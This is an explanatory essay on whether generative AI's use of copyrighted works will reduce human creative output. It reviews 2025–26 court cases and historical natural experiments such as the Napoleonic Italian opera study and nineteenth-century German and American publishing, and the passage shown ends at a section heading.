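# What natural experiments on copyright predict for creative work under generative AI

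## What is the dispute, and how can past changes in copyright help to settle it?

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, sell, perform and adapt a creative work for a limited time. The author of a novel, a song or a photograph normally gets it automatically, and can then license the work to others for money. Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. To train one, a developer copies an enormous collection of existing works and runs it through the program, which adjusts its internal numbers to fit the patterns in them. Many of these works are under copyright, and developers have often used them without asking or paying.

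People disagree about whether that is fair and whether it is legal. They also disagree about its consequences, especially whether humans will write, compose, draw and film less because of it.

Those who worry about AI's effect on creative work start from creators' income. In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance (2026), a US body for creators and rightsholders, told a New York court that a robust market in training licences already exists and that harm to creators' markets should count against AI developers. If developers can use the works without paying, that licence income disappears. The clearest argument that lost income would lead to fewer works is in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a June 2025 ruling in a suit by book authors against the owner of Facebook. The California judge warned that AI models could flood the market with competing books and so "severely undermine the incentive for human beings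 to create". The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) quotes those words and rejects them.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, expects the opposite. At the end of October 2026, the company published a post defending unpaid training and rewrote the top of its web page about the case (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). On that page, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI defines success as "empowering human authorship and journalism so there's more of it in the world", and maintains that training neither replaces the original works nor harms their markets. More authorship is OpenAI's aim, not its forecast, but the company plainly thinks its tools tend to increase it.

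Creators disagree about this. In *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, written for the Authors Alliance, Kang (2026) opposes the theory of market dilution (loss of sales to AI-generated works that compete with human works without copying any one of them). Kang argues that authors themselves build on earlier works and need the freedom to do so.

Most of these statements, and some of the research, come from people with a stake in the outcome. OpenAI says the plaintiffs in the New York case withdrew a key study in autumn 2026 after the company pointed out that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded it without saying so. Older evidence about copyright at least has the advantage that nobody produced it for this lawsuit.

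### Where the law stood in late 2026

In the United States the legal question is whether training is fair use, which needs no permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Two California rulings of June 2025 favoured developers on training, but each judge decided only on the facts of his case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. Meta won one of them, *Kadrey*, despite the judge's warning. In the other, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use but not a library of pirated copies, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounted. Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*, called a record. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals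 court upheld a win for the information company Thomson Reuters over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used summaries from a Thomson Reuters legal database to build a rival search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes it as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The ruling settles less than that description suggests, because Ross's tool was not generative, as Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes. The bigger test is the New York case against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the Justice Department has sided with the developers. As of 11 November, Judge Sidney Stein had approved 56 outside briefs but had not yet ruled, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

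The European Union has a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. It covers commercial users, but owners can opt out by objecting in advance. On 3 November 2026 Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, took the provisional view that training AI involves copying, that the exception covers it, and that this does not unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. He advises the EU's Court of Justice, whose judges may disagree with him. He also said that Google's use of publishers' articles to answer users' questions may breach the publishers' rights, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026). The matter is still open in the United Kingdom, where the exception for data analysis covers only non-commercial research. Ministers had favoured an EU-style opt-out but dropped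 it as their preferred option on 18 March 2026. By 13 October they had not set out an alternative, as the chair of the culture committee complained in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026). The picture agency Getty Images failed in the High Court to hold the developer Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright and has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

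### Why economists call copyright a trade

Writing a book may take years, but copying it costs almost nothing. If anyone could reprint a new novel on the day it came out, rival printers would push its price down towards the cost of paper and ink, and the author would earn nothing for years of work. Copyright gives its owner the exclusive right to make copies, so the owner can charge more than a copy costs and recover the cost of writing the book.

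The higher price under copyright also excludes readers who would pay what a copy costs to print but not the cover price. In addition, copyright requires later authors to get permission before they adapt, sample or translate a work. Economists therefore treat copyright as a trade-off between access to existing works and the creation of new ones. Stronger protection is worthwhile only if it leads to enough new work to make up for the lost access.

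American law rests on the same idea. The Constitution lets Congress grant exclusive rights in order to "promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". The US Department of Justice cites an appeals court's view that authors need a financial incentive but that absolute control over copying would sometimes reduce public knowledge. On this view, the purpose of paying authors is to get works created. Many people think instead that a developer who profits from a novelist's work owes her something even if she would have written it anyway. Data on how many novels are written cannot refute that moral view, but they can help test whether output will fall, because that is a question about behaviour.

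Behind the claim is a simple decision rule. A person or company makes a work if

expected revenue + satisfaction > cost.

Satisfaction covers every motive besides money, including the pleasure of the work, reputation and the wish to be heard. Cost includes the creator's time, valued at what else the creator could have done with it. Revenue is *expected* revenue because nobody knows beforehand which works will sell. An author may start a book partly for the small chance of a bestseller, so a change that cuts only the earnings of bestsellers can still discourage people who will never write one.

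Under this rule, some creators are much more sensitive to a fall in revenue than others, as these invented figures show. A novelist expects £9,000 from a book, values the satisfaction of writing it at £4,000 and puts the cost at £12,000. She writes it because revenue and satisfaction together exceed the cost by £1,000. She would still write it if her expected revenue fell by 5 per cent (£450), but not if it fell by 20 per cent (£1,800). An amateur poet who expects £100 in revenue, with £3,000 of satisfaction and £2,000 of costs, would write even with no revenue. A film studio that expects £103 million from a film costing £100 million, and values only the money, would cancel it after a fall of just 3 per cent.

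So the effect of losing revenue depends on how many works are only just worth making, which can't be worked out from theory. Economists summarise the effect as the supply elasticity, the percentage change in the number of new works when expected revenue per work changes by 1 per cent. If expected revenue per work falls by 10 per cent and the number of new works falls from 100 to 97, the elasticity is 0.3. An elasticity near zero would mean that most creators resemble the poet, while a high one would mean that many resemble the studio.

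The rule treats each work separately, so it ignores how income from one work affects whether its creator makes more. A songwriter with one large hit, for example, may decide to take five years off. Higher revenue can therefore reduce the output of the people who receive it, even as it draws others in. This is another reason to measure how output responds to revenue instead of deducing it.

### Three ways in which generative AI can change output

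Arguments about AI and creativity often run together three changes that enter the rule at different points.

One issue is unpaid training, in which a developer copies a novel to train a model and the novelist receives no fee. This leaves her expected revenue lower than if developers had to buy licences, but the same as before generative AI, since no one paid novelists for training in 2015. Unpaid training could also reduce creators' satisfaction, and those who resent the use of their work enough may publish less.

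Creators can also lose income to competition. People who would have bought a stock photograph, a jingle or a romance novel may take an AI-generated one instead, and creators then lose income they used to have. Yet copyright has never protected an author against a rival who copies nothing. Lawyers for the US Department of Justice make a similar argument about AI. They say that training and output are separate uses, and that output causes no harm of the kind fair use takes into account if it does not substantially resemble a protected work. They add that the young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn from them, and that nobody thinks she owed him anything when she later competed with him for readers. That may well be right as law, but predicting how much creative work people will produce also requires considering the quantity of competing work, and a model can add far more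 books to the market than Didion did if its users ask for them.

AI tools also make works cheaper to produce, which should lead to more of them. OpenAI gives the example of a historical novelist who uses a model to research a castle of the right period. The US Department of Justice gives the example of a writer with little money who can generate an image to go with an article instead of hiring a photographer or buying a licence. The photographer then loses the fee that the writer saves. This use of AI makes the article cheaper to produce but photographs less worth making, so the net effect on output depends on how writers and photographers each respond.

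Of the three changes, only unpaid training directly weakens copyright. Copyright law affects competition from AI indirectly. If the law required permission for training, some owners would refuse it, and models might arrive later or write worse. But a developer that had paid every author in full would still have a model that could produce rival books, so a licence fee would compensate authors without removing the competition. Past changes in copyright can show how creators respond when control over copying weakens. They can also show how creators respond to lost revenue in general, which helps in thinking about competition because a pound lost to piracy and a pound lost to AI count equally in the decision rule. They offer little evidence about the effects of cheaper production.

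### Measuring the effect of a change in copyright

Counting new works since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not separate the effects of unpaid training, competition and cheaper tools, because all three arrived at about the same time. The number of new books could also rise while the number that people write unaided falls. Because the three changes reached creators nearly everywhere, few were left unaffected to show what would have happened otherwise.

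Economists have tried to work out what better evidence would look like. The US Copyright Office's *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (February 2025) presents the views of a group of economic scholars, formed over several months of discussion, consultation with technical experts and a daylong roundtable. They tried to identify the economic features of AI and copyright that matter most, and to give other researchers a framework for answering specific policy questions. The principal contributors wrote the material, with editorial support from the staff of the Office's chief economist. Not every participant shares every view in it, and it is not official policy because the Office takes no position.

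Countries with strong copyright also tend to be rich and literate and to have many publishers, so comparing them with weak-copyright countries shows very little about the effects of copyright. A natural experiment is more useful. This is an event outside the researchers' control that changes conditions for some people but not for similar others, so researchers can compare the two groups. Wars and court rulings can create natural experiments. For example, Napoleon's conquests brought copyright to some Italian states but not to their neighbours, so researchers could compare how many operas each produced.

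Researchers usually make the comparison with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change over time in the comparison group from the change over the same period in the affected group. Suppose two regions, North and South, both publish songbooks, and only North adopts copyright.

| New songbooks per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (adopts copyright) | 20 | 32 | +12 |
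| South (no copyright) | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +6 |

Difference-in-differences uses the change in South to estimate that North would have published 6 more songbooks a year even without copyright. North actually published 12 more, so the other 6 are the estimated effect of copyright. Someone who looked only at North would attribute all 12 to copyright, while a comparison of the two in the later years alone might suggest that copyright does harm, because North still publishes fewer songbooks than South.

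This comparison assumes that without the new law North would have changed as South did. Nobody can observe that directly. Researchers can check whether the two regions changed together in earlier years, which helps, but regions that did so for decades can still diverge for some other reason. Researchers must also choose whether to expect equal changes in number or in percentage. South grew by 6 songbooks, or 20 per cent. A researcher who expects equal percentages would predict 24 songbooks for North, not 26, and would put the effect of copyright at 8.

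Like many real cases, the invented one is weak because it has only one affected region and one comparison region. Even if the archives hold many thousands of songbooks, the sample size is close to two, and a generous patron or a new printing house in North could produce the whole result. A statistical test that treats every songbook as separate evidence will make the finding look far more certain than it is.

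A second danger is attributing to copyright the effects of other changes made at the same time. Governments seldom change copyright law alone, and a conqueror who brings new copyright rules may also bring new censors, taxes and theatres. Adding more comparison regions does not solve this problem if the other reforms came to the same places as the copyright law.

The comparison can also mislead if creators move. Suppose copyright inspired no new songbooks, but composers who together write 3 a year left South for North, where they could now earn more. Had they stayed, output would have risen by 9 in both places, from 20 to 29 in North and from 30 to 39 in South, and the method would have reported no effect. Because they moved, North rises to 32 and South to only 36, so the method reports an effect of 6, counting the 3 songbooks once as North's gain and again as South's loss. Researchers can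 check for this by following individual creators, but not by only counting works by place.

A law might lead to many more songbooks that nobody uses, so researchers often measure quality as well as the number of works. By quality they mean how much people use, buy or perform a work, whatever its artistic merit.

Finally, "stronger copyright" can mean different things, and a result about one may not apply to another. Basic protection is having any enforceable copyright at all. An author who gains it can earn money from copies in the first years after publication, when most works make most of their sales. Term extension is a law that makes existing copyright last longer. The extra revenue comes decades after the author wrote the work, often after the author's death, so under the decision rule there is little reason to expect much response. Effective protection is the control over copying that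 creators have in practice. It can collapse even when the law does not change, as it did for recorded music when file-sharing spread around 2000.

Unpaid AI training does not change basic copyright protection or the length of the term, so a novelist can still sue a printer who pirates her book. But she loses control over one kind of copying, which makes unpaid training look most like a fall in effective protection. The comparison is imperfect because a pirated song can directly replace a sale of the same song, while readers never see a training copy. Any reduction in the author's sales comes through what the model later produces.

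## Did introducing copyright increase creative output?

*Copyright and Creativity. Evidence from Italian Opera During the Napoleonic Age* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compared the number of new operas in the Italian states that gained copyright through Napoleon's conquests with the number in those that did not, and concluded that basic protection raised output by 157 per cent. There is good evidence that output rose, but weaker evidence that copyright caused the whole rise, and 157 per cent is a generous way to express the increase.

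### How two states came to have copyright

Napoleon invaded northern Italy in 1796 and set up the Cisalpine Republic the following year, with Milan as its capital. On 9 May 1801 the Republic adopted a translation of France's copyright law of 1793. Composers received exclusive rights for life, and their heirs kept those rights for another ten years. Theatres could no longer perform a composer's work without consent.

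Most of the other Italian states came under French rule from 1804 onwards, when France was spreading its new civil code. The code left existing copyright laws in place but introduced none. Sardinia, Parma, Tuscany, Naples and the Papal State all adopted the code without gaining copyright. Austria, which ruled Lombardy and Venetia after 1815, kept composers' rights there, so only those two states had copyright until 1826. The case is useful because the timing of French victories had no obvious connection with how many operas a state was producing.

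The law changed how composers earned their living. A theatre manager, called an impresario, chose a story, obtained a libretto (the words) and hired a composer, who usually had four to eight weeks to write the music. Before 1801 the composer received a single fee on delivery. If the opera succeeded, a rival impresario could bribe a copyist for the score, or pay a minor composer to rebuild the orchestral parts from the printed vocal score.

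After 1801 composers could also charge for repeat performances. In January 1802 Giuseppe Mosca agreed to write an opera for La Scala in Milan for 3,500 francs, plus 250 francs for each repeat that season, so 14 repeats would double his pay. In 1803 Stefano Pavesi wrote from Venice to a theatre in Turin, where there was no copyright, to complain that its offer of 3,000 francs was less than he could earn in Venice. He had received 200 francs there for every repeat since 1801.

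Contracts like these show that the new right was financially valuable to some composers. But Giorcelli and Moser have no figures for composers' total earnings, so estimating a supply elasticity from their result requires guessing how much revenue rose.

### How many more operas?

Giorcelli and Moser used opera dictionaries and encyclopedias to collect data on 2,598 operas by 705 Italian-born composers. The operas premiered between 1770 and 1900 in eight states: Lombardy, Venetia, Sardinia, Modena, Parma, Tuscany, the Papal State and the Two Sicilies (the southern kingdom that included Naples). The main estimate compares the 20 years before the law with the 20 years after it.

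| New operas per state per year | 1781–1800 | 1801–1820 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy and Venetia | 1.575 | 4.550 | +2.975 |
| Six other states | 1.350 | 2.083 | +0.733 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +2.242 |

Their regression, which allows for lasting differences between states and for good and bad years across Italy, gives almost the same result, 2.20 extra operas per state per year. The 157 per cent comes from dividing this by 1.41, the average across all eight states before 1801.

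The 157 per cent figure compares the extra operas with what an average Italian state used to produce. A more useful comparison is with what Lombardy and Venetia would have produced after 1801 without copyright, because opera was growing elsewhere too. If the two states had added the same number of operas as the others, they would have reached about 2.3 a year. They actually produced 4.55, or 97 per cent more. If they had instead grown by the same percentage as the others, they would have reached 2.4, and the effect would be 87 per cent. Giorcelli and Moser also ran a regression designed for counts, which put the effect at 1.29 extra operas, or 92 per cent of the earlier average. The effect is still very large, but "output roughly doubled" is a fairer summary than 157 per cent.

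Much of the increase came from Milan. When Giorcelli and Moser exclude that city, their estimate falls from 2.20 extra operas to 1.05. Excluding Venice as well lowers it to 0.93, which they describe as a 66 per cent increase. They calculate that percentage from the original average of 1.41, which includes operas from Milan and Venice. Relative to the average of 1.15 for the remaining places, the increase is 80 per cent.

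These figures come from the March 2020 working paper. The final version, Giorcelli and Moser (2020), *Copyrights and Creativity*, appeared that November in the *Journal of Political Economy*, and its abstract reports the same main findings without numbers. Giorcelli and Moser repeat the 157 per cent figure in their own summary of the article, *Does Copyrights Increase Creativity?*, as does the economics blog Conversable Economist in its account. The main result therefore did not change on publication, though neither summary mentions the 66 per cent. Earlier drafts gave slightly different estimates. Giorcelli and Moser (2016), *Copyrights and Creativity*, put the effect at 2.1 operas and 150 per cent, while Iowa Public Radio's *More Copyright, More "Quality Works"?* reported 2.68 operas and 121 per cent from an early version.

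### Were the new operas any good?

A composer who is paid only for delivering an opera has little financial reason to care whether anyone performs it again. Rossini, annoyed at what impresarios paid, threatened to give them pieces with "nothing new in them but the variations". Fees for repeat performances reward operas that last, and the extra income might also let a composer spend longer on each one.

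Giorcelli and Moser used three measures of quality. The first is whether an opera appears in Alfred Loewenberg's *Annals of Opera*, a standard record of notable performances. The others are whether the Metropolitan Opera in New York performed it between 1900 and 2014, and whether Amazon sold a complete recording in 2014. Their averages work out at roughly these totals:

| New operas over 20 years | Lombardy and Venetia, before | Lombardy and Venetia, after | Six other states, before | Six other states, after |
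|---|---|---|---|---|
| In Loewenberg's *Annals* | 5 | 24 | 10 | 19 |
| Performed at the Metropolitan | 4 | 25 | 8 | 18 |
| On sale at Amazon | 1 | 17 | 3 | 18 |

After allowing for growth in the other states, Giorcelli and Moser report a 5.3-fold increase on the Loewenberg measure and a 7-fold increase on the Metropolitan one. The same calculation gives about a 12-fold increase on the Amazon measure. Good operas also became a larger share of the total. The share in Loewenberg started at 5.5 per cent and rose by about 10 percentage points relative to the other states.

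The multiples sound more impressive than the totals because the starting numbers were so low. With numbers this small, one composer can make a big difference. Rossini premiered more than a dozen operas in Milan and Venice between 1810 and 1820, and his talent might not have depended on copyright law.

### Did the same composers write more?

To deal with the Rossini problem, Giorcelli and Moser compared each composer's output with and without copyright. They found that composers produced 1.45 more operas per year with copyright, up from an average of 1.19, so output per composer about doubled. That average must cover only the years in which a composer premiered something, because the data for this period contain 515 composers and fewer than 700 operas. Most composers wrote one or two operas, so the comparison depends heavily on the minority who wrote several. When Giorcelli and Moser drop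 the most prolific fifth of composers, the estimate is similar (1.32) but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

They also found no composer who staged an opera elsewhere in Italy, before or after 1801, and then moved to Lombardy or Venetia once the law was in force. But 78 Italian-born composers who had worked in France or Austria returned to write in the two states in the 20 years after 1801, compared with 26 in the 20 years before. These returns do not explain the whole increase in output, since the other composers still wrote 1.11 more operas per composer per year, a rise of 92 per cent. The returning composers did contribute a lot to the rise in quality, but operas they wrote in Milan instead of Paris added only to Italy's output, not to the world's.

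The drafts differ on how much migration mattered. In 2016 Giorcelli and Moser wrote that immigrant composers drove much of the increase, counting anyone born outside the state as an immigrant. The 2020 check on movement within Italy counts only people who had already staged an opera in another Italian state. It would therefore miss a young Neapolitan who moved to Milan before writing his first opera, though he would be an immigrant under the 2016 definition. Christopher Sprigman's January 2016 review on the law site Jotwell quotes an early draft's finding that 43 composers born outside Lombardy premiered an opera there between 1801 and 1821. Some of them may well have come from the comparison states, which would make the estimated effect of copyright too large.

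Composers who only ever worked in the state of their first opera offer a cleaner test, because their own migration cannot affect the results. Their output did not increase. Giorcelli and Moser suggest that these composers lost commissions to talented composers returning home, and warn that there were very few of them. The group is also biased towards low output, since a composer who wrote a lot was more likely to get work in another state. Still, the result is some evidence against the claim that copyright made the same people write more.

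Higher pay may even have reduced some composers' output. Giuseppe Verdi wrote 14 operas in the 1840s and 7 in the 1850s, when performance fees and score sales had made him rich enough to stop working like a "galley slave".

### Could something else explain the rise?

Before 1801 the two groups of states had similar populations, incomes and numbers of opera theatres, and their output of operas moved together in the 1790s. The gap in output opened in 1801 and persisted. Such a quick response is plausible because an opera took only weeks to write.

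This evidence is limited because only two states adopted the law. Giorcelli and Moser report the average number of new operas per year in each state, and these figures show a less clear pattern than the group averages. In this table, © marks periods when a state had copyright.

| State | 1770–1800 | 1801–1825 | 1828–1839 | 1840–1864 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lombardy | 0.67 | 5.04 © | 6.17 © | 4.96 © |
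| Venetia | 1.35 | 3.44 © | 2.92 © | 2.52 © |
| Papal State | 1.00 | 3.44 | 3.00 © | 2.60 © |
| Two Sicilies | 2.10 | 4.64 | 17.08 © | 9.28 © |
| Sardinia | 0.81 | 1.68 | 2.50 | 2.96 © |
| Tuscany | 0.71 | 1.16 | 2.58 | 2.08 © |
| Modena | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.48 © |
| Parma | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.36 © |

After 1801 Venetia gained about 2.1 operas a year. The Papal State gained 2.4 and the Two Sicilies 2.5, both without copyright. Only Lombardy's gain stands out. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight states, Lombardy and Venetia, the two with copyright, had the third-largest gain, behind Lombardy with the Two Sicilies and Lombardy with the Papal State. A pair picked at random would do at least that well about one time in nine, and researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less before they rule out chance. Giorcelli and Moser report much stronger statistical significance, but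 they treat every state in every year as separate evidence. When they group the data by state, the margin of error grows by two-thirds. The estimate still passes their test, but they acknowledge that eight states are very few for a test of that kind.

There is also some doubt about which places had the law. Austria held Venice until the end of 1805. Giorcelli and Moser count Venetia as having copyright from 1801 because an official list of the territories under Cisalpine law includes Venice, and Pavesi's letter supports this. But the same list includes Modena, Bologna and Ferrara, which they treat as places without copyright. Bologna and Ferrara later belonged to the Papal State, so its surprising growth may partly reflect copyright. If so, the study understates the effect. Such a misclassification would not explain the growth in the Two Sicilies.

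French rule brought other changes besides copyright that could have increased output. Giorcelli and Moser read all 414 laws and announcements that the Cisalpine Republic issued between 1797 and 1805 and found that only the copyright law concerned the arts. Controlling for the number of years each state had spent under French rule also barely changed their estimate. Neither check accounts for Milan's becoming a capital, which drew artists and intellectuals there. *Delirious Hopes* (2015), an article on opera reviewing in Napoleonic Milan, describes the city under French rule as the earliest, embryonic modern city in Italy. Its successive governments also used opera as propaganda, so they had their own reasons to support it. And as Giorcelli and Moser noted in 2016, the French armies brought a gambling business that put roulette wheels in theatres. Gambling spread to the other occupied states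 too, but a theatre with a casino could presumably afford more premieres. The best answer to these concerns is the estimate that excludes Milan and Venice, which is smaller but still clearly positive.

Copyright increased output more in bigger cities. Cities with one theatre in 1800 gained 0.27 operas a year (about 125 per cent), and those with two or more gained 1.89 (182 per cent). Giorcelli and Moser conclude that copyright is worth more where there is a larger audience to pay for repeat performances. This is plausible, but by their account the only cities in Lombardy and Venetia with more than one theatre were Milan and Venice, so the comparison can't separate the effect of audience size from the effects of anything else happening in those two cities.

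Other kinds of writing and music increased too. The law gave librettos their own copyright. Theatres still paid librettists a lump sum, but the writers could now earn more from printed copies. Lombardy and Venetia gained 2.6 new librettos per state per year, a rise of nearly 90 per cent, and the share of operas with a new libretto rose by 53 percentage points from 16.5 per cent. Giorcelli and Moser accept that more operas need more librettos, but that does not explain why composers reused old ones less often. The two states also gained 3.4 symphonies, 5.9 songs, and 1.2 operettas, oratorios and similar works per state per year. A law covering all music would be expected to have this effect, but so would a general boom in Milan's musical life.

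Sprigman's main worry in Jotwell was that historians may have missed more premieres in some states than in others, which could make the comparison wrong. Giorcelli and Moser checked their list against a leading music dictionary for composers whose names begin with B or D, and theirs was more complete. That does not show that it was equally complete for every state. The law itself may also have improved the records in Lombardy and Venetia, because anyone who wanted to sue a copier first had to deposit two copies of the work at the National Library.

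The records of repeat performances are probably incomplete. They show no opera that premiered in Lombardy or Venetia after 1801 being restaged by another theatre there, which Giorcelli and Moser take as a sign that theatres obeyed the law. But their count for 1801 to 1820 has no restagings of any opera in the two states, including works from Rome and Naples that the law did not protect. There were 24 in the previous 20 years, and theatres are unlikely to have stopped restaging unprotected hits.

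Finally, impresarios commissioned operas, so composers seldom decided alone how many to write. Copyright made commissioning a hit more profitable because rival theatres nearby could no longer copy it for free. Some of the increase may reflect impresarios ordering more operas rather than composers becoming keener to write them. More revenue led to more work in either case, so the distinction matters little for whether copyright raises output, but it matters when applying the result to poets or painters, who can work without a commission. Sprigman adds that opera, like a blockbuster film, has very high fixed costs, and that cheap forms such as pop music may need copyright less.

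### Does a first right matter more than a stronger one?

Giorcelli and Moser argued in 2016 that the benefits of stronger rights "decline dramatically with existing levels of protection". This follows from the decision rule, because the 1801 law created a new source of income, while further protection can usually add only a little more. The study also found that longer terms brought no gain, which fits this argument.

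The six states that adopted copyright later, between 1826 and 1840, fit that pattern less well. They did so mostly for political reasons connected with Italian unification. Pooling all eight states, Giorcelli and Moser estimate that copyright added 2.6 operas per state per year to an average of 1.5, but that estimate includes Lombardy and Venetia. Among the later adopters, output in the Papal State did not rise after its law of 1826. In the Two Sicilies it rose sharply, but most of the growth came before the law of 1828, with 14 new operas a year in 1826 and 1827. The four states that adopted copyright in 1840 produced an average of 1.5 operas a year both in the 12 years before and in the 25 years after. Giorcelli and Moser also report that these four states each gained 2.9 operas per year. That estimate and their state averages cannot both be right.

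These states had no copyright before, so if introducing it were enough to increase output, they should have responded much as Lombardy did. They may not have because their composers could already earn fees for repeat performances by working in Milan. The small size of Parma and Modena may also explain it, since the right to charge for repeat performances is worth little where few theatres want to stage them. Introducing copyright can lead to a lot of new work, as it probably did in Lombardy, but only where the audience is large enough to make the right profitable.

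## Did countries with weaker copyright produce less?

On the whole, countries without copyright did not produce visibly less creative work, though we would expect them to if copyright roughly doubled the number of new operas in Lombardy and Venetia. The German states published far more books than England, American novelists grew in number while publishers freely reprinted British novels, and Europe's most famous composers mostly worked without copyright. But these countries differed in so many other ways that the comparisons can't show copyright had no effect. In some of them, creators also had more control over their work, or more income from it, than the label "no copyright" suggests.

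### Books in the German states and England

The economic historian Eckhard Höffner argued in 2010 that weak copyright explains why nineteenth-century Germany had so many books. England had had a copyright statute since 1710, but for a long time a publisher in one German state could reprint a book from another without paying. Höffner counts over 14,000 titles printed in Germany in 1843 and about 1,000 in England (Governance Across Borders, *Der Spiegel on the Explosion of Knowledge in 19th Century Germany*, 2010). The law blog IPKat (2010) quotes *Der Spiegel*'s comment that the German figure, relative to population, nearly reaches today's level. He reasons that German publishers had to bring out cheap editions before reprinters did, while London publishers faced no reprinters and sold small numbers of expensive books.

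The German total is sound. German History in Documents and Images' *German-Language Book Production in Central Europe* reproduces the book trade's own annual figures:

| Year | All German titles | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 11,080 | 993 |
| 1843 | 14,039 | no figure |
| 1851 | 8,326 | 829 |
| 1859 | 8,666 | 913 |
| 1869 | 11,305 | 999 |
| 1879 | 14,179 | 1,170 |

Höffner's year had the highest output between 1840 and 1878, so using it exaggerates the gap. But the average for the 1850s, about 8,700, was still far above England's 1,000.

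The kinds of books published matter more. Fiction made up only 8 to 10 per cent of German titles, which would mean about 1,100 to 1,400 works in 1843. Theological and devotional books were almost a sixth of the total in the 1850s, and Höffner found that most of the works of 1843 were academic. Professors who write to win a university post and pastors who write to save souls will usually keep writing without revenue. So the German lead was largest in the kinds of writing that depend least on copyright. A count of titles also gives a printed sermon the same weight as a three-volume novel, and a comparison of two countries' lists is reliable only if both use the same rules for pamphlets and new editions.

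Many other factors could explain the gap. The German states had roughly twice as many people as England and Wales, so the ratio of fourteen to one falls to about seven to one per person. Literacy was high in much of Germany, especially in Prussia. The dozens of separate states also had many universities, courts and churches, which employed people who wrote and bought books. An author whose manuscript offended one government could sometimes publish it under another. According to Legally Sociable's *German copyright > English copyright*, Matthew Lasar objected in *Wired* that Höffner shows a correlation, which need not mean that weak copyright caused the output.

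A more damaging objection is that much of Germany did have copyright in 1843. Prussia, the largest state after Austria, passed a copyright act in 1837. In January 1843 the British ambassador there, the Earl of Westmorland, compared it with English law. According to the archive Primary Sources on Copyright, he found that the Prussian act covered more kinds of work, lasted much longer and gave owners easier remedies against copiers. Höffner's defenders can reply that a Prussian act was of little use against a reprinter in another state, and that the habits of a cheap book market would outlast a change in the law. Both points are reasonable, but 1843 is still an odd choice of year to represent a country without copyright.

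The later figures don't settle the question either. German output fell by two-fifths between 1843 and 1849, which would be consistent with the new copyright laws doing harm. German History in Documents and Images attributes the slump mainly to the revolution of 1848–49, after which many publishers emigrated or went to prison and censors became more vigilant, though the decline had begun before the revolution. Output roughly doubled between 1880 and 1913, when copyright was well established. According to the same source, books were too expensive for most Germans between 1840 and 1890, so they borrowed from lending libraries. That fits poorly with the idea that cheap editions explain Germany's lead, at least in those years.

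Höffner also thought that German authors often earned more than English ones. Still, MacGarvie and Moser (2013) found in *Copyright and the Profitability of Authorship* that publishers paid writers of British fiction nearly twice as much after Parliament lengthened copyright in 1814.

### American authors and free British novels

The United States protected its own authors from 1790, but the same law expressly allowed Americans to reprint foreign works without permission, which remained legal until 1891. American authors therefore had to compete with British books on which publishers owed no royalty. Their position was closer to facing competition from AI than to having their work used for training without pay. British authors were closer to a novelist whose books train a model today, since they received no fee for a use they could not prevent.

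*Does Copyright Piracy Pay* (Khan, 2004) concluded that the United States benefited from not giving foreign works copyright protection. According to Copyright Evidence's entry on the paper, the data include 2,658 book prices from 1832 to 1858 and 1,367 literary authors from 1790 to 1920. Khan found no sign that cheap foreign books were undercutting American ones. American books were cheaper after adjusting for the type of book and its production cost. The Boston publisher Ticknor and Fields charged more for European books it had no legal duty to pay for than for copyrighted American ones.

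This evidence is weaker than it appears. Readers may have preferred European authors. If so, American books had to be cheaper to sell at all, and they might have sold for more without the competition. The price data also end in 1858, well before the boom in ten- and twenty-cent reprints of the late 1870s.

The evidence on authors is more persuasive. Khan gives more detail in a 2002 study for a British government commission, reposted by a law website as *Report on Intellectual Property Rights* (2024). The share of American authors who wrote fiction rose from 6.4 per cent before 1830 to 26.4 per cent by the 1870s, and authors wrote more books each. American writers' royalties also rose, though they should have had to accept worse terms if uncopyrighted British novels had made American ones hard to sell. Most non-fiction was safe from British competition anyway, because a book such as a British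 geography or school reader needed so much rewriting for American use that it was hardly worth copying.

Many people at the time disagreed. The publisher G. H. Putnam called international copyright "the first step" towards the great American novel, and American Heritage's *Copy Wrong* still takes that side. It argues that few publishers would pay an American when they could print a better-known British author for nothing, and that Herman Melville suffered as a result. Khan answers that lost income would discourage authors from writing books that were only just worth writing, not the best ones. That may be too confident, because nobody knows beforehand which books will be great, and *Moby-Dick* sold badly. But *Moby-Dick* and *Huckleberry Finn* were both published before the US adopted international copyright in 1891.

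It is hard to tell how the 1891 reform affected American writing. Between 1790 and 1829, two-thirds of best-selling fiction authors were foreign. Americans gained ground from the 1830s, long before the reform. They wrote two of the ten top best-sellers in 1895 and nine in 1910. Putnam would have predicted the jump after 1891, but Khan thinks it may only reflect a growing home market in which more writers could specialise. Lists of ten books from two separate years are too little evidence to choose between these explanations. They also measure Americans' share of the best-sellers, which can rise without anyone writing more.

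The larger weakness is that Khan has no comparison group. The American population grew from about 4 million in 1790 to 63 million in 1890, which would have increased the number of authors under almost any law. Khan's figures show that American fiction grew despite the free reprints, but not how much faster it might have grown without them.

### How British authors got paid anyway

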